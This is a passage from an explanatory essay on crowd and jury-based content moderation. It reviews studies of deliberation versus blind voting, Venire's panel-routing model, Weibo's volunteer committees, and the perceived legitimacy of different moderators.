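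Participants rated the juries above the platform's own process on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, though not on efficacy. Most (55%) liked the platform's process least of the three. Discussion was clearly better than blind voting only on care. They disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it. These are the opinions of people who had just served as jurors, and the experiment did not test whether either kind of jury got more cases right.

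*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested whether the same jury would decide similar cases in the same way. People who know they have met before may repeat themselves on purpose, so the researchers changed the pseudonyms that participants saw, which let a jury meet again without its members realising it. Based on earlier research, they expected discussion to make juries inconsistent, because a chance remark early on can pull the group in a different direction each time.

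Hu and colleagues report in their own summary that juries were as consistent as individuals, although an article on JD Supra, a website for lawyers, says groups were more consistent. According to the article, the study included 1,403 participants and 259 trials. It reports that juries that talked repeated their decisions about 63% of the time, compared with only about 46% when the researchers combined the separate judgements of people who had not talked.

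This consistency counts in favour of discussion, since a user whose post comes down while a similar one stays up has good reason to complain, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. A jury that misread the same coded slur every time would be consistent. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the consistency to polarisation, meaning that discussion hardened the opinion most members already held. If that opinion is mistaken, the jury will repeat the mistake with more confidence.

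Polarisation probably doesn't fully explain why decisions were more repeatable after discussion than when votes were counted, because counting votes also decides the case in favour of the initial majority. People who have discussed a case may apply the interpretation of the rule they agreed on to later cases. A platform could get some of the same benefit by adding that interpretation to its guidelines, where reviewers who missed the discussion could use it too.

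### Choosing which cases go to a panel

Most moderation teams can't discuss every post or get a second vote on each one. One moderator usually decides alone, even though two studies of large Reddit communities found that two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in one community and 23% in the other. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that predicts which cases need several moderators.

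Venire's model learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to vote, then predicts every moderator's vote on a new comment. Koshy and colleagues tested several ways of using these predictions. In each simulation, one randomly chosen rater judged a comment. If the system sent it to a panel, a second rater voted, and a third voted if the first two disagreed. The researchers checked how often the outcome matched the majority vote of everyone who had rated the comment.

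The best method sent a comment to a panel when the first rater's vote differed from the majority vote the model predicted. On a public collection of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of comments to panels worked nearly as well as sending all of them. This takes 1.3 to 1.6 votes per comment, compared with at least two if every comment goes to a panel. Sending the comments on which the model predicted the most disagreement did not improve agreement with the majority. When opinion is almost evenly split, the next rater is nearly as likely to join the minority as the majority.

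Savings were smaller in a more realistic test. Thirty-four crowd workers applied a rule from the Reddit community r/ChangeMyView that bans rudeness and hostility. Most comments in the training data had only one rating, as in real moderation logs. The system then had to send about 60% of comments to a panel to nearly match the result of sending them all. The model also predicted whether raters would largely agree on a comment, and was right 62% of the time, about the same as the crowd workers. That accuracy is weak, because the published precision and recall imply that always predicting agreement would have been right about 61% of the time.

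These tests measure agreement with the majority, so they cannot show whether panels made better decisions. In the toxicity test, the panel's votes also came from the same five raters whose majority was the standard, which inflates any panel's agreement score.

### Voting first and talking afterwards

Venire also combines the two procedures. Moderators cannot see how their colleagues voted on a panel case until they have voted themselves, and they can leave notes on the case in a small chat window. Koshy and colleagues interviewed eight Reddit moderators about this strict voting and a looser version, in which moderators openly suggest an action and anyone can make the final decision. Five preferred the strict voting and only one preferred the looser version.

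Five of them already asked colleagues for second opinions through side channels such as the chat service Discord. Their main worry about panels was the extra work. Three also worried about delay, and one said a decision three days later hardly matters because the discussion has moved on by then.

Blind voting can fail if moderators get an idea of their colleagues' opinions before they vote, either from notes or from the model's forecast of how the team will vote, which Venire displays beside each case. In a later trial with six moderators, several used the forecast to check their own judgement, and one said they would probably follow it if they were unsure and the model seemed certain. The team would then in effect be counting the model's forecast as a moderator's vote.

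Team members can also share evidence while keeping their verdicts private, for example by posting a link that explains a slang term. The drawback is that groups working from shared links gain less from each extra member, as in the study by Resnick and colleagues. Sharing evidence therefore seems most useful when one reviewer knows a fact that the others lack. Sharing a misleading source that everyone has already read does not help.

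Discussion also gives power to whoever runs it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) describes a procedure for AI models that judge another model's reasoning. Each model first judges alone. In any discussion that follows, every juror must speak at least once in each round, and a moderator decides who speaks next and when the group has converged. The moderator sees only the transcript, never the material under judgement. A moderator who had seen the material would form an opinion and could suppress dissent by never calling on the dissenter. Human teams could copy this safeguard by choosing a chair who has not read the post. Asking members in the minority to speak first would also help, because they are the most likely to give way.

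### Weibo's committees

The largest record of jurors voting separately comes from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Its May 2012 rules, available in English as DigiChina's *Sina Weibo Community Committee System (Trial)* (2012), set up two kinds of volunteer committees. Ordinary committees judged disputes between users, such as personal attacks, harassment and plagiarism, while expert committees judged false information.

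| | Ordinary committee | Expert committee |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of members | 5,000 to 10,000 users | 1,000 to 1,500 scholars, journalists and others |
| Jurors drawn at random for each case | 21 | 9 |
| Time to vote | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Votes needed for a decision | At least 11 | At least 5 |

The side with more votes won. If too few jurors voted, or the votes were tied, Weibo drew a new set of jurors and added their votes to the earlier ones. After three rounds without a decision, Weibo cleared the accused user. Jurors on ordinary committees could not come from the same province as the accused, and anyone with a connection to the parties had to abstain. Jurors also had to give a reason for their vote.

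This was a majority vote with a minimum turnout. A vote of six to five was enough to convict, so as few as six of the 21 invited jurors could decide a case. The rule for failed rounds favoured the accused, but it probably rarely mattered because it applied only after three failed rounds.

Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, collected 11 million public moderation cases from 2012 to 2021. Jurors judged 2.3% of them, or about 12% of the cases from 2012 to 2014, when the system was active. Weibo itself ruled on or dismissed about 41% of all cases and left 56% unanswered, nearly all of which were spam reports.

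Jurors cast about 84.5% of their votes for the user who had made the report, and that user won 95.6% of the roughly 259,000 jury cases. The votes were unanimous in 32% of cases and close, with a margin of at most a fifth of the votes, in about 6%. If every juror had an 84.5% chance of siding with the reporting user in every case, fewer than 16% of cases with 11 or more votes would be unanimous for that side. Some cases must therefore have been much clearer than others.

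The votes may have been one-sided because most reports were justified, rather than because jurors approved reports without weighing them. Jurors also cleared the accused more often than Weibo did when it ruled on cases itself.

| Type of case | Accused cleared by Weibo | Accused cleared by jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal abuse | 0.23% | 2.70% |
| Harassment | 2.84% | 7.40% |
| Plagiarism | 4.01% | 7.26% |
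| Misinformation | 0.10% | 9.84% |

Weibo chose which cases went to jurors, so jurors may have received more of the doubtful ones. The last figure for jurors is based on only 315 cases. A statistical model in the same paper shows jurors as friendlier than Weibo to reporting users, apparently because the model counts each dismissed report as a loss for the user who filed it, and Weibo dismissed many.

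Most cases did not need 21 jurors. Because 84.5% of votes favored the reporting user, the first two jurors would both have sided with that user in at least about 71% of cases, and a rule that stopped once one side led by two would have ended the vote there. Zhao and Hu suspect that Weibo wanted the votes as a public endorsement of decisions that might cause resentment. Their evidence is that cases with more complainants went to jurors more often. Among cases that Weibo did not ignore, jurors received 2.3% of those with one complainant and 37.8% of those with more than three.

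Jurors' effort seems to have faded. Zhao and Hu measured it by how unusual each juror's stated reason was, assuming that people who think about a case write something specific. A reason that makes up a share *s* of all reasons scores −log₂ *s* bits. The most common reason, "Decide.", appeared more than 1.2 million times and scored 2.12 bits, while a reason given only once scored 22.14. The average score fell over time in every group of jurors who joined in the same month. During 2013, more and more jurors entered only a space or a punctuation mark as their reason. New jurors also started with less effort than earlier ones.

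Over the same period, the share of cases won by reporting users rose and then settled at a very high level. This would be expected if tired jurors approved whatever they were shown, but the mix of cases also changed. In late 2013, Weibo began sending jurors far more cases of verbal abuse and harassment, the type in which they cleared the accused least often. Jurors may also have written short reasons because the cases were obvious. Without reference labels, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell or by how much.

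The system stopped working in 2014 for reasons that remain unclear. Weibo revived it in 2021 with hundreds of jurors per case, and users who report posts still win most cases by a wide margin. Users also still vote blind on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. *Digital Jurors* (2025) draws on interviews with jurors from both platforms. Weibo is heavily censored, and Zhao and Hu found few politically sensitive posts among the reports, so its experience is weak evidence of how jurors would handle political disputes.

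### Lenient and strict jurors

Weibo drew jurors at random, so some users faced stricter committees than others by chance. Zhao and Hobbs (2025), in *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions from User Jury-Based Content Moderation*, used this to study how a verdict affects the user who receives it. If two users post similar things and one draws stricter jurors, later differences in their behavior probably come from the votes. On average, votes against a user were followed by a large but brief fall in that user's offensive language. Women showed no such change after largely male committees voted against them, which fits earlier findings that people respond less to criticism from outside their own group.

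The study concerns behaviour, not accuracy, but its method works only because the choice of jurors affected the votes. That choice matters more in small teams. Suppose half of all jurors are strict and flag a borderline post 70% of the time, while the other half are lenient and flag it 30% of the time. About one in eight teams of three will be all strict and remove the post 78% of the time. Another eighth will be all lenient and remove it 22% of the time. A committee of 21 will almost never be so one-sided. Discussion might reduce such differences within a team, but it doesn't reduce differences between teams, and could widen them if it strengthens each team's starting opinion.

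### Decisions that people accept

Discussion and juries also appeal to platforms because users might accept their decisions more readily. Researchers say a body has perceived legitimacy when people regard it as entitled to decide, ideally even when they dislike the result. This is separate from whether its decisions are correct.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that people disagreed about sharply. They told each participant that a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had decided to remove the post or leave it up, but they had assigned both the decision and the decision-maker at random. Participants answered five questions about trust, fairness and authority, and the researchers added up the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

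Expert panels scored 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries. Juries did not differ significantly from contractors or algorithms. Whether the participant agreed with the decision mattered far more. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between strong agreement and strong disagreement, roughly four times the gap between experts and juries. The researchers deliberately picked divisive posts, so agreement may matter less on ordinary ones.

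Fan and Zhang's participants, who had served on a jury, viewed juries more favorably than Pan and colleagues' participants, who had only read a short description of one. In the second group, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, and 26% worried that the platform would not vet jurors properly. But 42% thought that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than single moderators. Pan and colleagues suggest that platforms tell users when several reviewers have checked a post, which would cost very little.

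*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans. Each respondent rated 20 imaginary juries that decided whether posts were harmfully misleading. The juries varied randomly in who sat on them and whether members discussed the content. Juries of ordinary people also varied in size (three, 30 or 3,000) and in whether members had passed a test of news knowledge. The survey asked respondents to suppose they disagreed with the jury's decision, because that is when legitimacy matters.

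People rated juries of ordinary people as more legitimate when the jurors discussed the content. A larger jury, a knowledge test, and a politically balanced or nationally representative membership also raised legitimacy, and the best-rated juries matched expert panels. On a seven-point scale for legitimacy, a panel of three domain experts who did not discuss the content averaged 4.17. Fact-checkers scored about the same, journalists 0.45 points lower, an algorithm 1.2 points lower, and a coin toss and the head of the social media company both about 1.4 points lower. A basic jury of three ordinary people, with no test and no discussion, scored between the experts and the algorithm. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still rated them above a basic jury.

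A platform cannot add hundreds of members to a small team, so the useful changes are the test, the balance and the discussion. However, the survey's respondents rated descriptions and never saw a discussion or its result. Their ratings also may not reflect accuracy. Even if a platform's small crowd teams did as well as a journalist, as some did in the study by Resnick and colleagues, it might still struggle to convince its users. Discussion could also reassure users while leading a team to repeat its first mistake.

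A platform can test whether discussion helps by recording each reviewer's vote before and after it, on posts with reference labels. The votes would show how often a lone reviewer who was right persuaded the others (*a*) and how often a lone reviewer who was wrong did (*b*). The value of discussion depends on these two numbers.
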